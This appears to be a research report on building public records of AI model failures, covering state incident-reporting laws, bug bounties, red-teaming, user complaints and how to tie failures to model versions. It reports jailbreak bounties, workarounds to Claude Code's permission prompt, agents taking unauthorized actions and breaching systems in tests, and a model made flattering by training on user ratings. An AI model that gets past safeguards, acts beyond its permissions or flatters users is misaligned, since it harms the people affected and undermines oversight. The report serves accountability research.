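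Even an anonymous total could help researchers check whether the public record is complete. If the state counted six critical safety incidents in a year and outside researchers could identify four that met the definition, at least two would be missing from the public record. Researchers couldn't assign them to a model, but they would know that some of the records listing no incidents might be incomplete. A total of zero would be harder to interpret, because the law's narrow definition excluded the Hugging Face breach.

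California's portal accepts confidential reports from members of the public as well as from developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. An outside company that suffered an intrusion the model's developer hadn't yet detected could therefore report it, but the state wouldn't have to review the report.

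In October 2026 three US agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. Hoefer reports that these include preserving evidence, keeping tamper-resistant logs, reconstructing what an agent did and preparing a report. The agencies want to hear about near misses too, which the state laws mostly leave out. A developer that followed these practices would have most of the information a failure record needs, but the guidance doesn't require it to publish any of this.

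Federal rules could also affect what the states receive. Both California and New York may let a developer meet its reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard. New York would still get a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities, according to the text of the law published by the New York State Senate. California doesn't require the federal standard to include reporting to the state, so the state's summaries could become less complete if a federal system replaced its own.

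### California's plan to widen reporting

The test breaches put pressure on California to change its law. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law's author, Scott Wiener, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted an earlier, broader bill. On 18 September 2026, Newsom told state agencies to recommend how the reporting duty could cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

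The agencies' report, dated 16 November, recommends wider incident reporting, mandatory safety standards and independent testing throughout a model's development and use. The official announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), also proposes giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown. Independent verifiers would send regulators unredacted findings, and the state would investigate after every shutdown order. None of this is binding until the legislature acts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

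A wider definition would bring in more cases, but outsiders wouldn't necessarily be able to use them. The announcement doesn't propose a field for the model version or public access to individual reports. If the legislature only widened the definition, officials might learn about another Hugging Face breach, but researchers would still rely on the companies involved to disclose it.

GovAI's proposals come closer to what a compiler needs. Its brief recommends reporting near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for more reliable ways to link an action to the agent responsible, rules on which data developers must preserve, and independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. An investigator with access to preserved logs could identify the model version even if the original report left it out.

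### Should the reports stay confidential?

Confidentiality may make reports more candid, because fear of lawsuits discourages candor in them just as it discourages postmortems. Hoefer points out that a useful report may describe which safeguards failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. A developer that expected its report to be published might complete California's form with a few sentences drafted by its lawyers.

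Evidence from other industries provides some support for this concern. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and found that few try to promote both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs. People are less likely to report a mistake voluntarily to an agency that can fine them for it. Wei and Heim suggest that policymakers may need separate systems for the two goals.

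Separate systems can still produce a fairly complete record. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the agency's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total and added information to another 7%. AI has no comparable network, and a bird strike is easier to notice than a subtly wrong answer, so we shouldn't expect such high coverage soon.

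The events of 2026 also suggest that AI developers will disclose some failures without a promise of secrecy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorized actions by AI agents between July and October, according to TechRadar. This is only modest evidence for openness, because some companies disclosed problems after others had exposed them. Disclosure could also be slow, as when OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there.

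California's rules only partly fit the case for confidentiality. Journalists and researchers can't see the reports, but the attorney general can share them with the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies. The attorney general can also seek penalties under the law and has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, so keeping reports from the public may do little to reassure a company that fears litigation.

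A safe harbour would address that fear more directly by protecting a company from some of the legal consequences of what it reports. GovAI recommends a pilot, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* made a similar proposal earlier. Legislators would have to limit this protection carefully. A company shouldn't escape responsibility for an injury by reporting it, but the state could agree not to use the report itself as evidence.

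Defenders of the present arrangement can also argue that it wasn't designed for outside researchers. The legislature's stated aim, in AGORA's copy of SB 53, was to inform authorities promptly about risks to public safety. Ziosi and colleagues say the law trusts companies to disclose evidence but gives government the power to check it. Confidential reports can serve both purposes. Companies can also learn from one another privately. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but says the details of its use are unclear. Outsiders therefore have little way of knowing whether the sharing works.

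For anyone compiling outcome labels, anonymity is a bigger obstacle than secrecy about the details. Each label has to be attached to a model, and the model's name identifies its developer, so even careful editing can't make a record both anonymous and useful for comparing models.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep the narrative confidential and publish a few facts after a delay, perhaps six months: the model version, the date of the event, the type of harm and whether it happened in public use. The delay would give the developer time to fix the fault, and a safe harbour would reduce the legal risk of reporting it. Researchers still wouldn't know the cause or much of the context. But the earliest records in the CVE list of software flaws were similarly sparse, and they were enough for people to confirm that they were talking about the same flaw.

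## What do bug bounties, red teams and users report?

Developers and officials can keep their own records private, but they can't control everyone who sees a model fail. Some outsiders look for flaws on purpose. A bug bounty pays people who report flaws that meet its rules. A red team attacks a system to test it, either at the developer's request or independently. Users come across failures while using the model and click a thumbs-down button, file a bug report or complain on a forum.

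A bounty hunter or red team can show that a failure is possible with effort, but only a report from ordinary use shows that it happened to someone who wasn't looking for it. If a tester gets a model to reveal another customer's data on the 300th attempt, the flaw is real, but perhaps no customer has ever encountered it. A customer who sees a stranger's address in an answer has evidence of a failure in use, even if nobody can reproduce it.

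Computer security specialists list flaws without waiting for attackers to exploit them, and there is a good case for doing the same with AI, which attackers also target. Like breaches in internal tests, these unexploited flaws belong in a failure record but not in its count of failures in use. A field for how each failure was found, with values such as "bounty", "test" and "use", keeps the groups separate. If attackers later exploit a flaw that a tester found, the compiler can add a row for the attack and link it to the flaw's row.

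### Twelve places to report a flaw

Someone who finds a flaw must first decide where to send it. For the FLARE-AI study, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. The experts included AI developers, security researchers and people who run incident databases.

The forms ranged from 7 fields, on OpenAI's security form, to 53, on one run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organization. Only three of the 12 systems let reporters stay anonymous. Nine offered a way to disclose reports publicly, and eight had some process for sharing them with other organizations. But the team found little evidence that developers published reports or shared them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

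Separate reporting systems affect comparisons between models. Researchers who had found flaws in several developers' models asked the team where to report them, and were often directed to several places, each with its own form. Someone who has time for only one form will leave a report against one developer and none against the others. Security researchers also warned that near-identical reports could flood a reporting system, and suggested using software to match reports by meaning instead of exact wording. Among the operators of existing systems, only Google and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University asked whether the flaw was already public.

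The experts who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. FLARE-AI's form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. Reporters first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form blocks the normal submission and directs them to specialist authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

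The form then produces a report in JSON-LD, a text format in which every item has a label that software can recognize. A program can pick out the affected model, the type of harm, the method of discovery and the reporter's plans for disclosure without interpreting prose. It can also convert the report into the formats that security organizations use and suggest who should receive it. The reporter can download the file and decide where to send it, and FLARE-AI keeps no central copy. Optional fields include steps to reproduce the fault and a session identifier, which would help the developer find the conversation in its logs.

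Labels still need checking. The study's sample report describes a researcher who extracted confidential details of a model. It gives "testing" as the method of discovery but classifies the case as a real-world incident in which harm had occurred, so a compiler who filtered for real-world incidents would count a test as a failure in use. The report also lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, although its description gives specific results for two other OpenAI models.

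Reports would be much easier to merge if organizations adopted the format, and several organizations have promised to connect their systems. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the format leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### What do the bounties accept?

The largest developers run separate bounties for conventional security flaws and for some kinds of model misbehaviour. A report of a flaw in a website's login page can therefore be subject to different secrecy rules from a report of a chatbot's dangerous answer.

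Anthropic's public bounty covers its infrastructure and code. The May 2026 policy excludes jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards), harmful content and hallucinations, and gives an email address for reporting them. The company pays only for the first reproducible report of a flaw, and pays once for flaws with the same underlying cause. Researchers must wait for written confirmation before telling anyone else. The bounty replaced the disclosure programme that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, which no longer accepts new reports (Anthropic, 2026).

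Under a second programme, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted applicants can earn up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests, if it yields detailed harmful information about biological threats. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Without permission, they can't reveal a jailbreak even after Anthropic has fixed it, or disclose information about the models they tested.

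OpenAI also divides its bounties between public and private programmes. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems such as harmful actions by its agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. Rewards go up to $7,500, according to the news summary *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The public bounty excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI tests resistance to some jailbreaks through a private programme on biological risks, whose participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled that programme's top reward to $50,000.

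OpenAI's older security bounty is more open. In a 2024 copy of the rules, OpenAI asks researchers to keep their findings confidential until it authorizes disclosure, which it aims to do within 90 days. Under a separate policy, OpenAI maintains a public page listing confirmed flaws that have a CVE identifier. Someone compiling failure records can use that page, but most of its entries probably concern software rather than a model's answers.

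Google began a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* gives the top reward as $20,000, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* gives it as $30,000 including bonuses. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) directs complaints about a model's content to the feedback button inside the product, because the button captures the model version and the user's context. The reports with the best version information therefore go into a private system.

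Google's disclosure rules are less restrictive than the non-disclosure agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* sums up Google's position as "we buy bugs, not silence", though researchers who want a reward must give the company reasonable notice and time to fix a flaw.

Mozilla's 0DIN programme takes reports about any developer's AI systems and coordinates with the companies affected. Longpre and colleagues counted ten fields on its form, nine of them required, and found that the programme has a route to public disclosure. Such a programme is useful for comparing models because the same intake rules apply to reports on all of them, although researchers still choose which models to test.

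Anthropic and OpenAI are most secretive about the bounty programmes that test models' resistance to universal jailbreaks, whose results would be among the most useful for a record of model behaviour. Outsiders can find out that a bounty exists, how much it pays and sometimes which model it covers, but not whether anyone won it.

### Why do the totals follow money and effort?

Google's published bounty totals come from its post on the first year of AI bounties, its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* and heise online's *Google*. For OpenAI, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* gives the security total, and a forum essay, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, gives a count for the safety bounty.

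| Programme | Period | Published total |
|---|---|---|
| Google, generative AI flaws | First year, from October 2023 | More than 140 reports and $50,000 in rewards |
| Google, invited AI event in Tokyo | April 2025 | More than 70 reports and $400,000 in rewards |
| Google, all AI flaws | 2025 | $890,000 in rewards |
| OpenAI, security flaws | April 2023 to March 2026 | 409 rewarded flaws |
| OpenAI, safety flaws | From launch to the essay's undated count | 6 rewarded flaws |

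The Tokyo event in April produced about half as many reports as the whole first year of Google's AI bounty and cost about eight times as much. Google had invited researchers to an event devoted to AI and paid them well, so these figures don't show that its models suddenly became much worse that month.

A count of reports also differs greatly from a count of confirmed problems. In the first year of Google's programme, about one in six of the 140 reports, or roughly 23, led a product team to act. Google's 140 reports are therefore not directly comparable with OpenAI's 409 rewarded flaws, and a comparison would also have to account for how long each programme had run. None of these totals is broken down by model.

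Interest in a bounty can also fade. OpenAI's security bounty opened in April 2023 and had accepted 50 flaws by mid-June, or about 25 a month, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. The total reached 409 by March 2026, an average of only about 11 a month after mid-June 2023. Researchers may have moved on, or OpenAI may have fixed the flaws that were easiest to find, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

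The safety bounty's low count is just as hard to interpret. Days after the launch, DIGIT reported two rewarded findings with an average payout of $500. By the time of the forum essay there were six, and the recent average was $250, the minimum payout. According to the essay, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but too few researchers may know about the programme, or OpenAI may be defining qualifying flaws narrowly to save money. Anyone using the count as an outcome label would need to know which explanation is right.

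A change in a bug bounty's scope can change its total even if the model stays the same. In 2023 OpenAI excluded problems with its models because they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Three years later it began paying for some of them. Scope can also hide a known weakness. Anthropic says in its policy that it is working on a general fix for ways around Claude Code's permission prompt for running commands, and that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if that work would fix them. Researchers could therefore find several new ways around the prompt without increasing the number of rewarded flaws.

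Google explains why jailbreaks are especially hard to count. Most affect only the session of the person who wrote the prompt, so their effect on other users is hard to judge. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, with no clear rule for when two are the same. A programme that paid for each variation could receive thousands of reports about one weakness.

Reproducibility rules exclude other cases. When Google's staff can't reproduce a reported failure, they can't always tell whether they are testing it incorrectly, the report is wrong, or the failure happens only about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, they would have about a 10% chance of seeing it in ten attempts and would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. OpenAI accepts some reports of hijacked agents only if the hijacking works at least half the time. This saves reviewers from investigating accidents, but a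 failure in 1% of sessions would affect many people if an agent handled millions of sessions.

Cheap AI tools have made report counts even less reliable. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting some reports to its bounty for open-source software after a surge of automated submissions, most of them invalid. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that the submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had announced in January that they were ending theirs.

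The tools also find real flaws. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program following ‘significant rise’ in AI* notes that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its monthly update in March 2026 and 966 in September, after it had begun using AI to look for them. The increase doesn't mean that the software became 12 times worse. An AI model that researchers examine with such tools will similarly have a longer list of known flaws than one released a year earlier, even if the two are equally sound.

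### How should a red-team finding be recorded?

A red-team report is hard to interpret without knowing how much work went into it. Suppose two models are equally safe, and testers find one flaw in each for every 50 hours of work. A team that spends 500 hours on one model will report about ten flaws, and a team that spends 50 hours on the other will report about one. Comparing flaws per hour helps only partly, because testers usually find the easiest flaws first and some testers are much better than others.

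The entry should include who tested, which version and what access they had, how long they worked, any limits on publication, and whether the developer fixed what they found. A contractor may need the developer's permission to publish, and an independent team may choose a famous model because the result will attract attention. This doesn't make their findings false, but it affects which ones become public.

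OpenAI's private bounty on GPT-5.5, for example, worked much like an outside red team. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* and the July announcement give the details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who tested | Vetted specialists in biological red-teaming |
| Model | GPT-5.5 |
| Period | Applications opened 23 April 2026; testing ended 27 July |
| Hours worked | Unknown |
| Task | One prompt that gets answers to all five safety questions |
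| Result | Unknown; a non-disclosure agreement covers findings |
| Fixed? | Unknown |

The model and dates are unusually clear, but without a result the row can't contribute to an outcome label. OpenAI could publish only whether and when anyone won the full reward, without revealing the method. If it kept the questions, reward and time limit the same for later models, researchers could compare a simple outcome across models, though imperfectly, since testers learn from earlier rounds.

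Findings from Anthropic's current jailbreak bounty are harder to assign to a version because participants test through an alias that follows the company's latest and most advanced model, so each finding needs the date of its test. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for breaking a safeguard system that it had not yet deployed. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a later round, which raised the reward to $25,000 for another unreleased system. Findings from those two rounds are pre-release evidence and belong with the benchmark scores. If a flaw is fixed after release, its row should remain under the version that had it, with the date of the repair.

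A report of no problems needs as much detail as a report of a flaw. If a team tries a method 300 times independently without success, it can say with 95% confidence that the method works less than about 1% of the time, though it learns little about methods nobody tried. Without the number of attempts, "no serious problems found" supports almost no conclusion.

Longpre and colleagues describe an exercise at the DEF CON security conference, Generative Red Team 2, that handled several of these problems well. Organizers gave participants documents that explained a model's intended use and scope. Participants had to support their reports with statistical evidence, and an independent panel settled disputes. A finding that passes this kind of review deserves more confidence than a screenshot of one bad answer.

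### Who notices a failure first?

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's services between June 2020 and February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI cloud services, and automated monitors detected the other 61.7%. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%.

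The 38.3% of incidents reported by people in this study includes reports from Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers, so it isn't the share reported by users alone. The incident count also includes false alarms, which made up 6.6% of the reports from people and 11.0% of those from monitors. Removing them would raise the human share slightly, to about 39%.

Most of the incidents probably had little to do with the content of a model's output. In a smaller sample of severe cases, 49.8% involved poor service performance and 35.7% involved failed deployments. The remaining 14.5% involved invalid output, either low-quality answers or faulty content filters. Chen and colleagues say that users often identify invalid output, which makes sense because a server can return a wrong answer without any technical error. Complaints may therefore matter more for a record of model behaviour than the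 overall figure suggests, but the study doesn't give a separate figure for bad answers.

The gap may also have narrowed since then. At the time, 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for older kinds of service. The data come from one company and end in early 2024. They are good evidence that monitoring missed many faults while these services were new, but weaker evidence of the share it misses now.

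Sidhu and colleagues say some of the gap will remain because, when harm is spread thinly across many people or organizations, each developer may see too small a signal to trigger an alarm. Someone affected then has to report the harm. Older high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

### What can a complaint prove?

Users can report failures through a feedback button in the product, an issue tracker (a public list of reported software faults), a forum or a formal complaint to a company or regulator. The feedback button is the easiest to use and can send the conversation with the report, but outsiders rarely see these reports. A good issue tracker entry gives a date, the user's set-up and steps that others can try, though it often concerns the tool around a model more than the model itself. Forum posts are easy to find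 but hard to verify. Formal complaints take more effort, so there are fewer of them, but they tend to include more evidence.

Even a developer with access to all its feedback can miss a real problem. In early August 2025, Anthropic could not distinguish the first complaints about its serving bugs from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

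An example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a service answers a million requests a day and users normally flag 5,000 of the answers. A fault spoils 0.8% of answers, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that initially went to the wrong servers. If users flag one in ten of those 8,000 answers, complaints rise by 800, or 16%, which might also happen on a busy day. If the fault spreads to 16% of requests, as it did in Anthropic's worst hour, and users still flag one in ten spoiled answers, they would send extra complaints at a rate of 16,000 a day, which the company could hardly miss.

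Complaint volume depends on many things besides quality. A popular launch brings more users and more complaints. Chen and colleagues found that the number of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services had grown nearly tenfold after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, which they attribute to the popularity of the GPT models. A news story about a fault can prompt people to report problems they would otherwise have ignored, and one user can post the same complaint in several places. Some complaints result from the customer's own mistake. Incorrect use by customers caused 14.1% of the severe incidents in Chen and colleagues' sample.

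Many users won't know that an answer was wrong, and many who do will just try again without reporting it. A compiler can treat a surge in complaints as a reason to look for a cause around that date, but shouldn't record the number of complaints as the number of failures.

Privacy controls like Anthropic's make it harder to find a failure's cause, and a forum complaint without its conversation may be impossible to check. Sidhu and colleagues note that logging user data raises privacy concerns even when a company removes names, because others may still be able to identify the users. Developers could ask the user's permission to examine one conversation, and FLARE-AI's session identifier would help with this. But people may be least willing to share conversations about their health or personal crises, where some of the most serious failures happen.

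User ratings stop being an independent measure once a developer trains on them, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update it withdrew. A researcher who used them to measure outcomes could record an improvement when flattery had made the answers worse. Flattery could also reduce written complaints, because flattered users have less reason to object.

If the developer used ratings in training, or won't say whether it did, independent graders could assess a random sample of conversations without seeing the ratings. To get a sample, outsiders would need the developer's cooperation or conversations donated by users. A written complaint about a specific wrong answer can still support a row in the record, because the failure happened regardless of how the developer trained the model.

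The table compares what each source can contribute.

| Source | What one report proves | What inflates the count | What suppresses the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | If the company confirms it, a flaw existed that met the rules | High rewards, special events, AI search tools | Narrow scope, duplicate rules, secrecy |
| Commissioned red team | The tested configuration could fail under deliberate effort | More hours, deeper access, skilled testers | Short contracts, the developer's control over publication |
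| Independent testers | The same, if others can reproduce the result | Famous targets, the prospect of publicity | Lack of access, confusing reporting routes |
| In-product feedback | A user disliked a particular answer | Growth in use, frequent requests for ratings | Unnoticed errors, training that rewards approval |
| Issue tracker | A user had a problem with a particular set-up, if the details check out | Repeated or automated reports | The technical skill needed to file a report |
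| Forum post or formal complaint | Someone alleges a failure in use; logs can confirm it | News coverage, repeated posts | Embarrassment, privacy, the effort of complaining |

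## Which model version failed?

A complaint usually names a product, such as ChatGPT or Claude Code, which doesn't identify the model. The snapshot behind a product name can change. The rest of the configuration can change too, so two people using the same weights on the same day may get noticeably different answers. Whoever compiles the record has to work out which snapshot and configuration were running when the failure happened.

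### What do the names refer to?

Other companies' software sends requests to a model through an interface called an API, and each request includes a model name. The rules for these names differ between developers, and even between models from the same developer.

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot whose weights never change. The similar-looking claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the latest dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names with the 4.6 generation, and says many people wrongly assume that the undated names get redirected to newer versions.

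OpenAI's *Changelog* records releases or updates of the alias chat-latest on five dates between May and October 2026. At first the alias pointed to the "Instant" model then in ChatGPT, and by August it pointed to the latest model for paying subscribers. None of the entries gives a snapshot identifier, so someone compiling failure records can sort complaints about chat-latest by date but can't tell which snapshot each one concerns. OpenAI did name both the old and new snapshots in January, when it moved the alias for a small voice model, gpt-realtime-mini.

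Google says its stable Gemini models "usually don't change". Its "latest" aliases switch with every new release and may point to an experimental model. Google gives two weeks' notice of a switch by email, so someone compiling records who isn't a customer could easily miss it.

Retirement dates can rule out some versions, because requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 30 November 2026 as the retirement date for Sonnet 4.5, so a complaint about an answer from Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's API in December 2026 must have the wrong model or the wrong date. Anthropic's dates don't apply to Amazon Bedrock, which sets its own. GitHub (2026) scheduled Sonnet 4.6 for removal from its Copilot coding assistant for most customers in August 2026, although Anthropic lists the model as active until at least February 2027. The compiler therefore needs separate retirement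 dates for each access route.

Retiring a model also makes its old failures harder to check. OpenAI plans to shut down two dated GPT-4o snapshots in its API on 14 January 2027, after which few outsiders will be able to rerun a prompt on them. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access when it retires a model, and has committed to preserving the weights.

### One snapshot, several configurations

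A model's behaviour can change even when its weights don't. Anthropic warns that updates to its request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic occasionally cause minor differences. If a previously stable model starts behaving oddly, the company considers such an update the most likely cause. The serving bugs of 2025 caused larger differences.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed a bug in how it encoded images for them that had made both models worse at understanding images. The models' names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. In March it had fixed a smaller bug of this kind in GPT-5.4, eight days after that model's release. Faults like these can affect both halves of a back-test, because a benchmark score from the first few days may be too low.

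A change to the system prompt can also cause a serious failure. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began mentioning an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes a company statement that someone had modified the system prompt so that Grok would give a specific response on a political topic. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count three incidents that year in which users of the social network X received responses from Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

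The May episode belongs in the record as a failure of Grok on X. It is weak evidence about Grok's weights, since developers train models to follow the system prompt. A company running the same snapshot with its own prompt might have seen nothing unusual.

### An exercise: Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem is good practice in attribution. Users had complained for weeks that Claude Code was getting worse, but their descriptions didn't match. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models, while the weights stayed the same.

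| Change | Dates | Models | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | People who kept the default setting |
| Discarded reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | People who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Brevity instruction | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | People whose sessions used the new system prompt |

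The effort setting controls how long a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. Most users kept the new default even after the company made the setting more visible.

When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once to make the session cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used tools in odd ways.

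The brevity instruction told the models to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had found no problem. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 therefore got worse partly because of an instruction meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy.

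In less than seven weeks, people using Opus 4.6 in Claude Code could have had any of five configurations:

| Period | Changes in effect |
|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Lower effort |
| 26 March to 7 April | Lower effort and discarded reasoning |
| 7 to 10 April | Discarded reasoning |
| 10 to 16 April | None |
| 16 to 20 April | Brevity instruction |

Anthropic's current specifications for Opus 4.6 list its default effort as high. Anyone who checked only those would miss the five weeks when Claude Code defaulted to medium.

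The complaints in the next table are invented, but the dates and models come from the postmortem.

| Complaint | Changes in effect | Link to a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code: after lunch, it forgot why it had edited a file | Lower effort, discarded reasoning | Discarded reasoning, probable |
| 2 April, Opus 4.6 through the API: worse code than last week | None | Unknown |
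| 12 April, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code: keeps repeating itself | None, if the program was up to date | Unknown until the user gives the program's version |
| 14 April, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code: careless edits | Not applicable, as Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April | Unknown; the date or the model is probably wrong |
| 18 April, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code: clipped answers and poor code | Brevity instruction | Brevity instruction, probable |
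| 18 April, "Claude", no product given: poor code | Depends on the product | Unknown |

Two changes were in effect when the first user complained, so the date alone can't identify the cause. The forgetfulness and the lunch break both suggest that the discarded reasoning was responsible. Lower effort may also have contributed, unless the user had set it back to high.

The API complaint has the same date and model, but Anthropic says the changes did not affect the API, so the complaint overlaps none of them. The user may still be right that something was wrong. The cause could be an undiscovered fault or ordinary variation between answers.

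To interpret the 12 April complaint, we need to know which version of Claude Code the user had installed. Anthropic had fixed the bug that discarded the model's reasoning two days earlier, in version 2.1.101, but a user who hadn't updated may still have had it.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports two more complications. Some users found that Claude Code was handing tasks to the smaller Haiku model more often than they expected, which they could see only in detailed logs, so a complaint about Opus 4.6 might concern work that Haiku did. Another user said the brevity wording was still in the system prompt after Anthropic announced its removal. If so, the last date in the table is too early. Both points come from users' accounts, so a compiler should add them as notes without changing the dates.

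Users' own logs can be much better evidence than their memories. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, with more than 230,000 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing to editing first. According to InfoQ, Anthropic's postmortem doesn't confirm all of this analysis, but the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic found.

### What should count against the model?

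Many products combine a language model with other software, and a fault in any part can look like a bad answer from the model. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) classified 150 failures in such systems by where each began.

| Where the failure began | Incidents | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, which finds documents for the model | 38 | An outdated search index |
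| Generation, where the model writes the answer | 31 | False answers based on poor documents |
| Tools | 29 | A slow outside service that holds up everything else |
| Orchestration, which coordinates the steps | 28 | Endless retries |
| Integration, which passes data between parts | 24 | Data that changes format on the way |

In one company's system, a scheduled job changed how the search index represented documents but not how it represented users' questions. The search began returning irrelevant documents, and the model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user's complaint prompted an investigation. To that user, the model would have seemed to be making things up.

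Only 31 of the 150 failures began in the generation component. Paul and Nandy say that generation failures frequently result from poor retrieval earlier in the process, so some of those 31 shouldn't count against the model alone.

But the one-in-five figure doesn't describe AI failures in general, because the study included only incidents with a documented root cause in systems with at least two interacting AI components. A simple chatbot that gave dangerous advice wouldn't have qualified. Of the incidents, 97 came from 12 open-source projects and the other 53 from a small number of organizations. Paul and Nandy cite another study, in which 45.7% of 705 failures reported by users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen came from the environment or infrastructure. People often run these models on their own equipment, so the share may differ for models that a developer hosts.

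The narrowest rule is to count a failure against the model only if the weights caused it. An engineer can test this by changing one component and checking whether the failure disappears, as Anthropic did when it removed lines from the system prompt. This rule suits a back-test of a snapshot's benchmark scores.

One could object that a model's weights also affect how well it handles bad input. In the nine-day case, the search fault started the problem, but the model arguably made it worse, since a better model might have flagged that the documents didn't answer the question.

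I would record the main cause and any contributing cause in separate fields. For a back-test, researchers can then count failures in which the weights were either the main cause or a contributing one, and check whether the result changes if they count only the main cause. A buyer choosing a finished product should count every failure in it.

### How to link a failure to a version

1. **Fix the date.** Use the time of the failure, not of the complaint, and give a range if the exact time is uncertain. In Paul and Nandy's sample, failures that produced normal-looking but wrong output took an average of 4.2 days to detect. Claude Code's brevity instruction lasted only about four days, so a complaint about it could easily arrive after its removal.
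2. **List the configurations live at that time.** Changelogs, postmortems, retirement pages and saved copies of documentation are the main sources. Include versions that the developer was still rolling out.
3. **Narrow the list by access route and symptoms.** Ask which product the person used, whether they had changed any settings and, for installed software, which version they had.
4. **Mark the link confirmed, probable or unknown.** Grade the link to the version separately from the link to the cause.

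A link is confirmed if logs show the version, the developer identifies it, or reliable evidence of the date and route leaves only one candidate. It is probable if one candidate fits clearly better than the others. If several fit about equally well, or an essential fact is missing, the link is unknown. A compiler who wants a numerical rule could require a probability of at least 80% for "probable", as long as the rule is set before counting starts.

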